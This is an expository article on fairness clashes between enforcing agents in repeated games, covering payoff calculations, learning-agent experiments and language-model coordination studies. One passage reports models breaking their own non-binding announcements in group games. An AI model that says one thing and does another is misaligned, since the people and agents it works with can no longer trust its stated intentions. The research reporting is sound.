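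Enforcing agents can penalize departures from their target outcomes, but they can't guarantee those outcomes. *Zero-determinant* strategies are stronger. Each one forces a linear relation between the players' payoffs, such as "player 2's average payoff is 1.2", whatever the partner does. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2018) proves that the relations forced by any set of these strategies can all hold at once, so two players can never force a payoff to two different values. Two enforcing agents, however, can have incompatible targets, and when they do, both incur penalties.

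### What counts as a violation

The agents in the table compare actions with a schedule. Stastny and colleagues trained agents that instead check whether the partner gained by departing. At each step, the agent estimates how much more the partner received than it would have by cooperating, and punishes when the partner has gained too much. In the running game, player 2 gets 0 in round 1 and would have got 1 by playing B, so it has gained nothing and player 1's agent does not punish.

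That avoids the punishment, but the agents still fail to coordinate. When one of these agents always aimed for Bach and the other always aimed for Stravinsky, neither classed the other's play as cheating, yet each averaged a payoff of 0. Stastny and colleagues argue that a clash of fairness rules should be treated differently from cheating, but their basic agents had no response to it beyond withholding punishment.

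In a more complex game, the same test did mistake a partner pursuing equality for one that was cheating. Two players move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. One coin can be collected only if both players step on it together, and the other only by the player of the matching colour. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total payoff, but one player benefits more. A rule that favours equality therefore lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. A utilitarian agent treats this as cheating because its partner gained by it, and retaliates by keeping the partner from collecting any coins.

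Unlike in the running game, the agents here record violations at different times. The disadvantaged player takes a coin that its own rule allows, and its partner punishes it. To the first player, the punishment is an unprovoked attack, which its own agent may then punish.

This pattern has a close parallel among people. *Normative conflicts and feuds* (2012) reports an experiment with a public good, a project that benefits everyone in the group no matter who contributes. In one version, some members benefited more than others, so several rules about how people should behave were plausible. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment in this version than in one where everyone benefited equally. The experimenters use the term "feud" for a series of mutual retaliations that begins when someone enforces a rule. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the losses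 from feuds wiped out everything the group gained from cooperating.

When an agent cannot observe its partner perfectly, or the schedule involves chance, a single unexpected action is weak evidence that the partner has deviated. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) studies agents that run a statistical test on the history of play and punish only once the evidence is strong enough. It proves a version of the folk theorem for them, provided that the test rarely flags a compliant partner or misses a deviating one. A more accurate test would not prevent this clash, however, because player 2 really is departing from player 1's schedule, and the test would only detect that more reliably.

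Some agents apply their standard to how the partner learns. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) describes a family of algorithms called learning tit-for-tat, which maximise a welfare function according to a specified schedule of learning steps and punish a partner that deviates. If the partner's designer chose a different welfare function, its learning steps would presumably look like deviations, so punishment could start before either agent had settled on a way to play.

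### How much each kind of punishment costs

The long-run averages depend on what the agents do after they record a violation. In this table, L is the number of rounds a punishment lasts.

| Response to a violation | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None; both keep to their schedules | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the most damaging single action forever | 0 | 0 |
| Play the minimax mixture forever | 4/3 | 2/3 |
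| Single action for L rounds, then resume the schedule | 2/(L + 2) | 2/(L + 2) |
| Single action for L rounds, then restart the schedule | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax mixture for L rounds, then resume the schedule | (2 + 4L/3)/(L + 2) | (2 + 2L/3)/(L + 2) |

Without punishment, the players choose differently in odd rounds and both choose Stravinsky in even ones, so each averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1. This is already a poor result for player 1, which could guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by playing B with probability 1/3, whatever its partner does.

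**Permanent punishment with single actions.** Player 1 repeats B and player 2 repeats S, so they never coordinate again. This outcome is fragile because either player would gain by giving in. Player 1 could switch to S and get 2 a round, or player 2 could switch to B and get 1. But the agents' programs do not allow either switch.

When both agents punish permanently with mixtures, the players meet at each concert in 2/9 of the rounds and get their minimax values, 4/3 and 2/3. The two mixtures also form the mixed equilibrium of a single round, so once both agents have switched to them, neither player can gain by acting differently, even if its designer reprograms it. Mutual punishment is therefore harder to escape with mixtures than with single actions, although it wastes less.

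Compared with no punishment, the mixtures give player 1 a third of a unit more and player 2 a third less. A designer of player 1 who expected a clash and considered only these two possibilities would choose the harsher one.

If punishment is temporary, player 1 resumes its schedule after a clash and L rounds of punishment. The next concert on the schedule is Stravinsky, so the players meet once, and the Bach round after that causes another clash. Each cycle lasts L + 2 rounds and gives each player a total of 2, so the average payoff per round is 2/3 when L = 1, 0.4 when L = 3, and about 0.17 when L = 10. These averages are the same if a public coin picks player 1's concert each round instead of strict alternation, because the players then meet once, on average, before each clash.

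"Resuming" can also mean returning to a schedule tied to the round number. If player 1's agent does this, scheduling Bach for every odd round, the average payoff depends on whether the punishment length L is even or odd. When L is even, punishment ends just before an even round and the average is 2/(L + 2), as before. When L is odd, punishment always ends just before a Bach round, so the agents clash again immediately and average zero.

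The same thing happens if punishment is temporary and player 1's agent then restarts its schedule, as a literal reading of "return to the original path" would suggest. The schedule begins with Bach, so each punishment is followed immediately by another violation. If the schedule began with Stravinsky, restarting it would give 2/(L + 2). Whether the agents ever meet can therefore depend on which option the schedule starts with, an arbitrary detail that neither designer would think of as a matter of fairness.

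**Temporary punishment with mixtures.** The average payoffs start at (1, 1) for L = 0 and move towards (4/3, 2/3) as L grows. With L = 3, they are 1.2 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2. The two payoffs always add up to 2, so longer punishments only move payoff from player 2 to player 1. The payoffs at each target add up to at least 4.

### Why forgiveness does not cure the problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, temporary punishments are often enough to restore cooperation, because the players then return to an arrangement that both recognise. But in the running game, each agent returns to its own arrangement. The punishment has not changed either agent's target, so the next Bach round produces another violation.

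With single-action punishments, the agents do better the more quickly they forgive, but their payoffs reach at most (1,1), which they get by not punishing at all. To do better, at least one of them has to change what it plays in odd rounds. They reach (2,2) if player 1 gives up Bach, and (3, 1.5) if player 2 accepts Bach in half the rounds.

A designer also can't simply leave out the punishment. The running game's targets hold without it, but in games where a player can gain by cheating, an agent that never punishes gives its partner a reason to cheat. Yet in a clash, even the shortest punishment, a single round, reduces the average from 1 to 2/3.

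A very forgiving agent can make things worse. Littman and Stone's Godfather forgives as soon as its partner has played the partner's half of the target once. Suppose that player 1's Godfather aims for Bach every time and player 2's for Stravinsky every time, and that both punish with their minimax mixtures. Because the mixtures are random, each agent occasionally plays the action the other is waiting for. The other agent then forgives it and returns to its own target, which the first agent is not aiming for. In the long run, both choose Bach in 3 rounds out of 16, both choose Stravinsky in 3, and they choose differently in the remaining 10. Player 1 averages 18/16 ≈ 1.13 and player 2 averages 9/16 ≈ 0.56, which is less than each would have averaged if neither had ever stopped punishing.

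Littman and Stone called Godfather a *leader* because it is designed for a partner that adapts. They warned that two leaders can do badly together, since each relies on the other to adapt. They also described a simpler leader, Bully, which picks the action that gives it the highest payoff when its partner makes the best reply. In the running game, Bully would always play B as player 1 and S as player 2, so two Bullies would average (0,0) even though neither punishes the other.

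### The best that two equilibrium agents can do

All of these averages are low. A designer might do better with a cleverer program, but only up to a limit that follows directly from the definition of an equilibrium.

Call the pair of strategies that produces the Nash target (N₁, N₂), and the pair that produces the egalitarian target (E₁, E₂). Both pairs are equilibria. When the agents meet, player 1 uses N₁ and player 2 uses E₂. Writing V₁ and V₂ for the players' average payoffs, we have:

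- V₁(N₁, E₂) ≤ V₁(E₁, E₂) = 2. Player 2 is using E₂, and E₁ is a best reply to E₂, so N₁ cannot do better against it.
- V₂(N₁, E₂) ≤ V₂(N₁, N₂) = 1.5. Player 1 is using N₁, and N₂ is a best reply to N₁, so E₂ cannot do better against it.

So neither player can get more than the *other* agent's target would give it. Here the upper bound is (2, 1.5), and every result in the table above is below it for both players. The bound applies to any pair of equilibrium strategies with these targets, including strategies that exchange messages first, since the messages are part of the strategies.

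The players could in principle reach the bound, and there are ways to design agents that do. For example, they could meet at Stravinsky in four rounds out of six, meet at Bach in one, and miss each other in one, for totals of 12 and 9. That wastes far less than any of the clashes above, but neither player does better than they would have by giving in. Player 1 would also average 2 by accepting Stravinsky every time, and player 2 would also average 1.5 by accepting the alternation.

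An agent never benefits from insisting on its own target against a partner that certainly won't change, so the case for insisting depends on partners that might give way. In simulations of a similar game, *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) found that players of one stubborn type got their preferred equilibrium against every kind of learning agent they faced. When two of these stubborn players met, both held out and both earned 0. A designer who doesn't know which kind of partner to expect has to weigh both cases.

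### Agents with generous targets

Stastny and colleagues state a stronger bound in an appendix: each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two targets, whichever agent holds which target. They say this follows because both targets are equilibria.

For the clash above, their formula gives the same answer, (2, 1.5). But the equilibrium argument limits a player only to what the partner's target would give it, not to what its own target would give it. This makes no difference if each agent enforces the target its own player prefers, because the partner's target is then always the less favourable one. That is probably the usual case, since people tend to judge fairness in their own favour. If the agents are generous, the stronger bound can fail.

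Exchanging the roles shows this. Player 1's designer now favors equal payoffs, although this lowers its own player's payoff by one unit per round, and its agent expects Stravinsky every time. Player 2's designer prefers the Nash rule, although this lowers its own player's payoff by half a unit, and its agent alternates. The equilibrium argument now shows only that player 1 gets at most 3 and player 2 at most 2. The formula in Stastny and colleagues' appendix would still give 2 and 1.5.

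A small example shows that player 1 can get more than 2. Suppose its agent plays S until player 2 plays B, and from then on follows the alternating schedule. Triggering this change would lower player 2's payoff from 2 to 1.5, so the agent's strategy is still part of an equilibrium with the egalitarian target. Player 2's agent alternates and ignores departures from the schedule, which is part of an equilibrium with the Nash target. When the two agents meet, they fail to coordinate in the first round and then alternate forever. Player 1 averages 3. With discounting at γ = 0.96, the failed first round reduces this to about 2.86.

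This agent succeeds because it accepts a departure that benefits it. Agents that only check for compliance treat such a departure as a violation, so they can clash even when both are generous. In round 1, player 1 plays S and player 2 plays B. Each is trying to give the other more than the other's own target provides, but each records a violation. If neither punishes, they coordinate only in even rounds and their average payoffs are (1,1). If both punish forever with single actions, player 1 repeats B and player 2 repeats S, and the payoffs are (0,0). If both punish for L rounds and then resume the schedule, each averages 2/(L + 2). These payoffs are the same as when each agent favoured its own player. Persuading designers to be less selfish would therefore not prevent the clash if they are unselfish in different ways.

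### A proof that the clash can be severe

The upper bound limits how well two enforcing agents can do. Stastny and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 1, about how badly such agents can do. It uses *pure minimax values*, which apply when the punisher has to repeat a single action. In the running game, these values are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

The proposition says that, for two different welfare functions, there are strategies that maximise each of them and that clash as follows when one player uses the first and the other player the second. From some round onwards, neither player gets more than its pure minimax value. The result makes several assumptions:

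- The same game repeats in every round, and players discount later payoffs.
- Combining one player's strategy for the first target with the other's for the second always gives a result that is not Pareto optimal.
- Both targets can be reached without randomising.
- Each player's pure minimax value is strictly lower than its payoff under the target it prefers.

The running game meets the last condition, because player 1 prefers the Nash target, where it gets 3 rather than 2, and player 2 prefers the egalitarian one, where it gets 2 rather than 1. The proof constructs the strategies in four steps:

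1. Give each agent the least forgiving punishment. It follows its target until the partner's action differs from the schedule once, and from then on it repeats its most damaging single action forever. Two agents with the same target never trigger this, so the strategies still maximise their welfare functions.
2. Let agents with different targets meet. Both players do worse than under the targets they prefer, so at some point one of them must play an action that the other's schedule does not allow. The other agent starts its permanent punishment.
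3. The punished player now gets at most its pure minimax value, which is less than its preferred target would give it. Play can no longer be following that target, so its own agent will sooner or later record a violation and start punishing as well.
4. Both agents now repeat their most damaging actions forever. Even the best reply to such an action would give a player only its pure minimax value, and the player's own punishing action may do worse than the best reply.

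Steps 2 and 3 happen in the same round in the running game, but in the coin game they could happen at different times. One agent would punish first, and the other would then record that punishment as a violation.

For the running game, the proposition is weaker than the direct calculation. It guarantees only that player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1, while the strategies it constructs give both players 0. Even the agents that never punish, which get (1,1), stay within these limits. The proposition is useful because it covers every game that meets its conditions, including games too large to work out by hand.

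The result also shows only that enforcing agents with different targets can end up at or below their pure minimax values, not that every such pair does. The proof uses permanent punishments, and some pairs that punish differently do better. Suppose that both designers, whatever their targets, make their agents respond to a first violation by switching to the six-round pattern that reaches the upper bound, and punish anyone who departs from that pattern more harshly. Both targets remain equilibria, because neither player can gain by triggering the switch. When the agents clash in round 1, they move to the pattern and average (2, 1.5), which gives player 2 more than its pure minimax value of 1. The designers would not need to agree on what is fair, but they would need to have chosen the same pattern.

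## Experiments with learning agents and language models

A designer who needs an agent for anything larger than a concert game will usually train it instead of writing out its strategy. Training might make the agent flexible enough to avoid the clash, or it might cause failures that can't be predicted from a payoff table. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues ran the first direct tests. They trained agents in pairs, then had agents from different training runs play each other.

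*Self-play* is play between agents that trained together, and *cross-play* is play between agents that trained separately. A designer working alone can test only self-play, but deployed agents face cross-play. Stastny and colleagues also compared cross-play between agents with the same welfare function to cross-play between agents with different ones. Failures between agents that share a welfare function are ordinary coordination problems, such as mismatched schedules. Any further loss between agents with different welfare functions comes from their different targets.

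### LOLA: anticipating the partner's learning

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. One is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its strategy in whichever direction would raise its own payoff if its partner's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step too, and accounts for how its own strategy will affect that step.

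Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two strategies. In the running game, these are the probabilities of playing B after each possible outcome of the previous round. Player 1's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The term δ∇₁V₁ is an ordinary learning step of size δ. The rest is specific to LOLA. Player 2's expected step is η∇₂V₂, so ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1 can change that step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how player 1's payoff changes with player 2's strategy.

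In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) rewards reciprocity. If player 1 cooperates only after player 2 has cooperated, player 2's learning step moves it towards cooperation, which benefits player 1. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA learners arrive at tit-for-tat, usually cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. The designer never specifies a fair outcome, so any outcome the agents aim for is a by-product of training.

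LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each learner tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. In the running game, each player might therefore begin by trying to teach its partner to attend the concert that the player itself prefers.

### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

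The other method does start from an explicit idea of fairness. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* in 2017 for agents that maximise the sum of the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues let the designer replace that sum with any welfare function w. Their version works as follows:

1. **Train the target.** Two strategies learn together to maximise w. The agent keeps one and uses the other as its model of a cooperative partner.
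2. **Train the punishment.** A separate strategy learns to make the partner's payoff as low as possible. (The original method punished by playing selfishly.)
3. **Keep an account.** The agent tracks how much the partner gains by departing from the target, as described earlier.
4. **Punish and return.** If the partner has gained too much, the agent punishes it and then resumes cooperation. It simulates 20 steps of play to work out how long the punishment should last.

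Stastny and colleagues first tried long simulations in step 3 too. This made the estimates so noisy that agents punished partners who had done nothing wrong, so the final version compares only the immediate reward from the partner's actual move with that from the cooperative move.

They used two welfare functions. One is the utilitarian sum, and the other subtracts a penalty for inequality. In a simplified form, with average payoffs x and y, the second is

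x + y − β|x − y|

where β sets the size of the penalty. (The actual version calculates the penalty from smoothed running totals of the rewards.) If the players of the running game choose Bach in a share λ of rounds, the sum is 4 + λ and the gap is 3λ, so this function equals 4 + (1 − 3β)λ. For β above 1/3, it is largest when the players always choose Stravinsky, and for β below 1/3, when they always choose Bach. Alternation is never the unique optimum. The experiments therefore compared the two ends of the Pareto-optimal edge and did not include an agent that was designed to aim for the Nash target. Stastny and colleagues say in their draft that they chose these functions mainly because standard learning methods can maximise them.

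### Four games and a common score

The four test games differ in whether a player can gain by cheating a cooperative partner and in whether the players disagree about which cooperative outcome is best.

| Game | Can a player gain by cheating? | Do the players prefer different cooperative outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | yes | no |
| Running game | no | yes |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
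| Asymmetric Coin Game | yes | yes |

In the original Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and get 1 point for picking up any coin. When a player picks up a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points, so the best joint policy is for each to take only coins of its own colour. In the asymmetric version described earlier, the players must collect some coins together, and one player benefits more from those coins. This version is the only one of the four games with both difficulties, so an agent has to distinguish a partner that is cheating from one that has a different idea of fairness.

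Payoffs in different games are not directly comparable, so Stastny and colleagues convert each result to a score. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculate

[w(result) − w(failure)] / [w(best possible result) − w(failure)]

and keep the highest value. "Failure" means a complete breakdown of cooperation, which is (0,0) in the running game. Both (4,1) and (2,2) score 1, because each is the best possible result under one of the two functions.

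This avoids choosing one fairness rule as the standard, but the score doesn't show which player did well. It can also penalise a good outcome that neither function favours. With β = 1, for example, the Nash target of (3, 1.5) scores only 0.9, although it is also Pareto optimal, like the other two.

### Results in the running game

The most useful numbers for the running game are the average payoffs that Stastny and colleagues report in the March 2021 draft. Each average covers 40 training runs or, for LOLA in cross-play, 40 randomly chosen pairs. The last column gives the share of rounds in which the players met. It is calculated from these averages as (x + 2y)/6, because a meeting at either concert adds 6 to x + 2y and a failed meeting adds nothing.

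| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds in which they met |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 | almost 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequality-averse, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequality-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
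| Tit-for-tat, one of each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The experiments with tit-for-tat agents isolate the effect of the welfare function. Agents from separate runs almost always coordinated if they shared a welfare function and never did if they didn't, regardless of which player had which function. Separate training alone reduced the payoffs of two utilitarian agents by only about 3%. Training gave agents with different functions no way to resolve their conflict.

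The LOLA agents failed even though no designer had chosen different welfare functions for them. Because their strategies depended only on the previous round, they could settle into always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky, or alternating, and different runs of the same program settled on different patterns. These patterns match the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash targets, so the agents behaved as if their designers had disagreed about fairness.

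In cross-play, LOLA agents did slightly worse than two players who each chose between the two options independently and with equal probability every round. Such players would coordinate half the time and average (1.5, 0.75). Player 1's average payoff of 1.30 was also just below its minimax value of 4/3. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to punish departures from their own pattern, as tit-for-tat does.

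LOLA is weaker evidence than tit-for-tat about disagreement over fairness, because it may fail even when designers agree on what is fair. Stastny and colleagues expect unmodified LOLA to fail in the symmetric concert game too, where every impartial welfare function recommends the same even split.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma hides the problem

In the same experiments, separately trained LOLA agents always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the draft's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. All four bargaining rules select mutual cooperation, so a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent never have a reason to punish each other.

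Like the prisoner's dilemma, the original Coin Game has only one cooperative outcome, in which each player takes its own coins. Agents can therefore pass a cross-play test in either game. Many researchers did not run this test, and in self-play the agents have already settled on a target together. Stastny and colleagues note that scholars in other fields, including Duncan Snidal in international relations (1985) and Richard McAdams in law (2008), had already criticised the prisoner's dilemma as a general model of cooperation.

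Agents that use different learning methods can do poorly in cross-play even in a prisoner's dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired successors of LOLA in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid. Two agents using a method called Shaper earned about 16.5 each per episode, and two using another called M-FOS earned about 16.3. When a Shaper agent played an M-FOS agent, they earned only 7.3 and 5.1. Poor cross-play alone is therefore not evidence of a fairness dispute. Stastny and colleagues' comparison between agents with the same welfare function rules out other causes in the running game.

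### The asymmetric Coin Game

In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues got less uniform results. Two utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 in cross-play, and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. When one agent was utilitarian and the other inequality-averse, the score was either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which welfare function.

The way these agents detect cheating suggests an explanation. If the player who benefits more from the shared coins has the utilitarian agent, the other player takes some coins of its own and the utilitarian agent punishes it for cheating, as in the clash described earlier.

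If the two agents switch roles, the disadvantaged player is utilitarian and keeps going for the shared coins, although its partner would let it take some of its own coins. Its partner has no reason to punish it for giving up this gain, so the players continue to collect shared coins and the total stays high. The score of 0.92 would then not show that the disadvantaged player gets less than even its partner considers fair.

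Generosity did not help in the running game. Both assignments gave (0,0), because players who go to different concerts get nothing, even if they chose generously. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a generous departure can still leave the partner with plenty of coins to collect.

The average of 0.12 and 0.92 is 0.52, but this weights the two assignments equally, and designers are unlikely to choose them equally often. If each designer finds the rule that favours their own player more convincing, the player favoured by the utilitarian rule gets the utilitarian agent and the other player gets the inequality-averse one. If the explanation above is correct, this is the assignment that scored 0.12. Stastny and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores, but a gap of 0.8 is probably too large to be noise.

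LOLA showed little of this effect. Most of its runs in the asymmetric Coin Game ended close to the egalitarian outcome. To get two groups to compare, Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. Pairs with different labels did only a little worse than pairs with the same label, as expected with such similar targets.

### Limits of these experiments

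Stastny and colleagues tested two welfare functions in games with two players and few possible actions. They assumed that each agent knows its partner's payoffs exactly. This assumption is especially important for tit-for-tat, which needs that information both during training and after deployment to tell whether the partner has gained by a move.

Stastny and colleagues also discarded some training runs. In the running game, they left out agents that were supposed to maximise the utilitarian sum but learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they dropped LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins. They chose the training settings that gave the best results in self-play.

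These choices are reasonable for studying what happens when agents have different targets, since an agent with the wrong target would confuse the comparison. But an agent like those in the discarded utilitarian runs works well in self-play, where its partner has the same target, so its designer might never notice that the target is wrong. The agent would then clash with a properly trained agent that has the same welfare function.

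Later work on learning agents has mostly tried to improve LOLA. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses: it requires knowledge of how the partner learns, its estimates are noisy, and it accounts only for the effect on the partner's next step. M-FOS and Shaper are designed to account for longer-term effects.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) repeated several of the original experiments on these methods and did not reproduce all of the results. LOLA's result in the prisoner's dilemma was easy to reproduce, with an average of −1.04 per round compared with the original −1.06. But LOQA reached its published behaviour in at most one of three runs, and Advantage Alignment did so in none. M-FOS passed the paper's threshold for self-play in the Coin Game in only one of three runs. These checks used the prisoner's dilemma and the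 Coin Game, where the players have no competing fair outcomes to choose from, so a method could pass all of them and still fail in the running game.

### Language models that insist on their favourite

When a language model plays such a game, the experimenter describes the payoffs and the previous rounds in words, and the model replies with its next move. The model has no explicit welfare function, although its training may have made it tend to act as if it had one.

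In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 ten-round games with one another. GPT-4, the strongest model, got 99% of its best possible score in games where one outcome suited both players and 87% in games of the prisoner's dilemma type. It got only 80% in the family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes, an older name for Bach or Stravinsky. In the paper's version, the players got (10,7) if they met at football and (7,10) if they met at the ballet.

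In another experiment, GPT-4 played with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, so the two players matched only half the time. It scored 50 points over ten rounds when it could have scored 85 by taking turns. Changing the labels, the cover story and the payoffs did not alter this behaviour.

GPT-4 failed to alternate with the program even though it could predict the program's moves. When Akata and colleagues asked for a prediction, it identified the alternating pattern from round 5, or from round 3 if they told it that it was observing someone else's game. When they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it started alternating in round 5. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt increased the human players' scores and the rate at which they coordinated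 with GPT-4, but it made no difference to human scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

No impartial fairness rule recommends that one player always get its favourite outcome in a symmetric game, so GPT-4's behaviour looks like self-interest or habit. If it was self-interest, it was ineffective, because it lowered GPT-4's own score. The prompt suggests that GPT-4 could make a useful prediction but had failed to act on it. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may not share its habits.

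Another result from the same experiment shows how easily one could mistake a failure of coordination for a dispute about fairness. When two copies of the alternating program played each other for ten rounds, they never chose the same option in the same round, because each began with the other player's favourite and then alternated. Yet both were designed to produce the same even division.

The result for GPT-4 and Llama 2 also depended entirely on their roles. They made the same choice in every round when GPT-4 was player 1 and in none when it was player 2. This resembles the asymmetric Coin Game, but the cause was much simpler. Llama 2 chose football in either role, while GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, which was football only when it was player 1.

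Later models vary widely in how well they coordinate. In repeated play of the same type of game, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models in high-stakes stories with the structure of well-known games. In the Battle of the Sexes, without communication, the models chose the same option in 47% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected if both players chose at random.

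*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model against each other and found that even they can fail to coordinate. Identical reasoning helped when both players wanted the same outcome, since the copies tended to choose the same obvious option, but it hurt some models in the Battle of the Sexes, where the players have different favourites and one has to give way. One model scored −0.88 in that game, on a scale where 0 means doing as well as the Nash equilibrium. Two copies of one model presumably have the same idea of fairness, so different rules are unlikely to explain that failure.

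### Pairing models from different developers

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) found that pairs of models from different developers did better than pairs of the same model in some of the hardest cases. The opposite would be expected if developers' models followed incompatible standards of fairness. In the experiments, two models share a stock of resources, and each has private projects that need particular combinations of them. In each of four rounds, each model can send up to five messages, and then both buy resources at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round.

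The researchers paired Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six combinations, for 720 games in total. This table gives joint rewards as a percentage of the maximum when the models' goals conflicted most:

| Pair | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 56.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 79.8% |
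| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% |

Two of the three mixed pairs did clearly better than either of their members did in self-play, and the third matched its better member's self-play result. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits can help when goals conflict. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible, and the pair of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 then did worse than two copies of GPT-5 mini.

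These results are good evidence that pairing models from different developers need not cause a breakdown, but they don't test different fairness rules. In the scenarios used, both models could earn the same maximum alone and the best joint outcome could favour either one equally, so an impartial rule would have little reason to favour one model over the other.

Yao and colleagues used only scenarios in which every model could find the best allocation when working alone with full information, so the losses came from the interaction. In the scenarios with the most conflict, letting the models exchange messages raised the average joint reward in self-play from 18.0% of the maximum to 63.2%. The remaining causes of failure included sticking to early proposals, losing track of what had been agreed, and settling for equal splits when another division would have earned more in total.

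Equal splits are the closest of these to a fairness problem, but both models follow the same rule and lose by it, whereas the agents in the running game lose because their rules differ. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern in 160 simulated trading tasks. Models reached agreements easily, but even Claude, which did best on this measure, came within 5% of the largest possible joint gain only 21.2% of the time. Its deals were both efficient and reasonably even only 8.5% of the time. The benchmark measures evenness by the product of the two gains, so the score already favours the Nash rule.

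*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a larger comparison, of 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Sixteen of the models played every other model as well as themselves. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates varied much less, from 62% to 85%. However, the coordination category combines the Battle of the Sexes with games in which the players' interests coincide and one in which they are opposed, so these rates don't measure how well the models handle competing fair outcomes.

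Affonso also included the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share of a sum and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the whole. In cross-play, the models' average claims lay between 32% and 51%. Most claims in that range are compatible, and two players who each claim 41% leave 18% unclaimed. But an equal split is the obvious answer to this game, so fairness rules don't conflict in it.

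Affonso's results suggest that some language models punish defection much as enforcing agents do. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so 83.6% and 0.3% of the time, which is close to permanent punishment. If such a model treated a partner's different idea of fairness as defection, the conflict could last for the rest of the game. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Affonso tested the nine strongest models, including Opus 4.6, only against fixed strategies.

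*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing a clash between two sets of norms. GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played ten rounds in groups of five. Before each round, every model wrote a private plan and then made a non-binding announcement of what it would do. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and persisted through the last.

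Groups made up of a single model show why announcements are hard to interpret. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama and GPT both broke their announcements more than 96% of the time. The Llama models announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged a payoff of 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 for full cooperation. The GPT models all ordered expensive meals and got 2.00 each. A partner that punished every broken announcement would therefore punish the cooperative Llama models as readily as the selfish GPT models. However, the disagreement in the mixed groups is about what an announcement means, and could arise even between models that agree on what division is fair.

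Some groups fail to cooperate even when everyone wants the same outcome. In the stag hunt, players do best if they all choose "stag", but a player who chooses it alone does poorly. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) combined models from four families and found no cooperation without communication. Models from a single family cooperated 52.2% of the time. When the mixed group could send one-word messages, the models quickly began to use "stag" as a signal.

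### Do language models have different fairness rules?

Language models' fairness rules can clash only if the models follow such rules, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared models' divisions of resources with several standards, including equality and maximising the smallest share. The models' answers matched human preferences poorly. Some models also behaved very differently when choosing from a list of divisions than when proposing one. Two designers using the same model could therefore get different targets because they posed the task differently.

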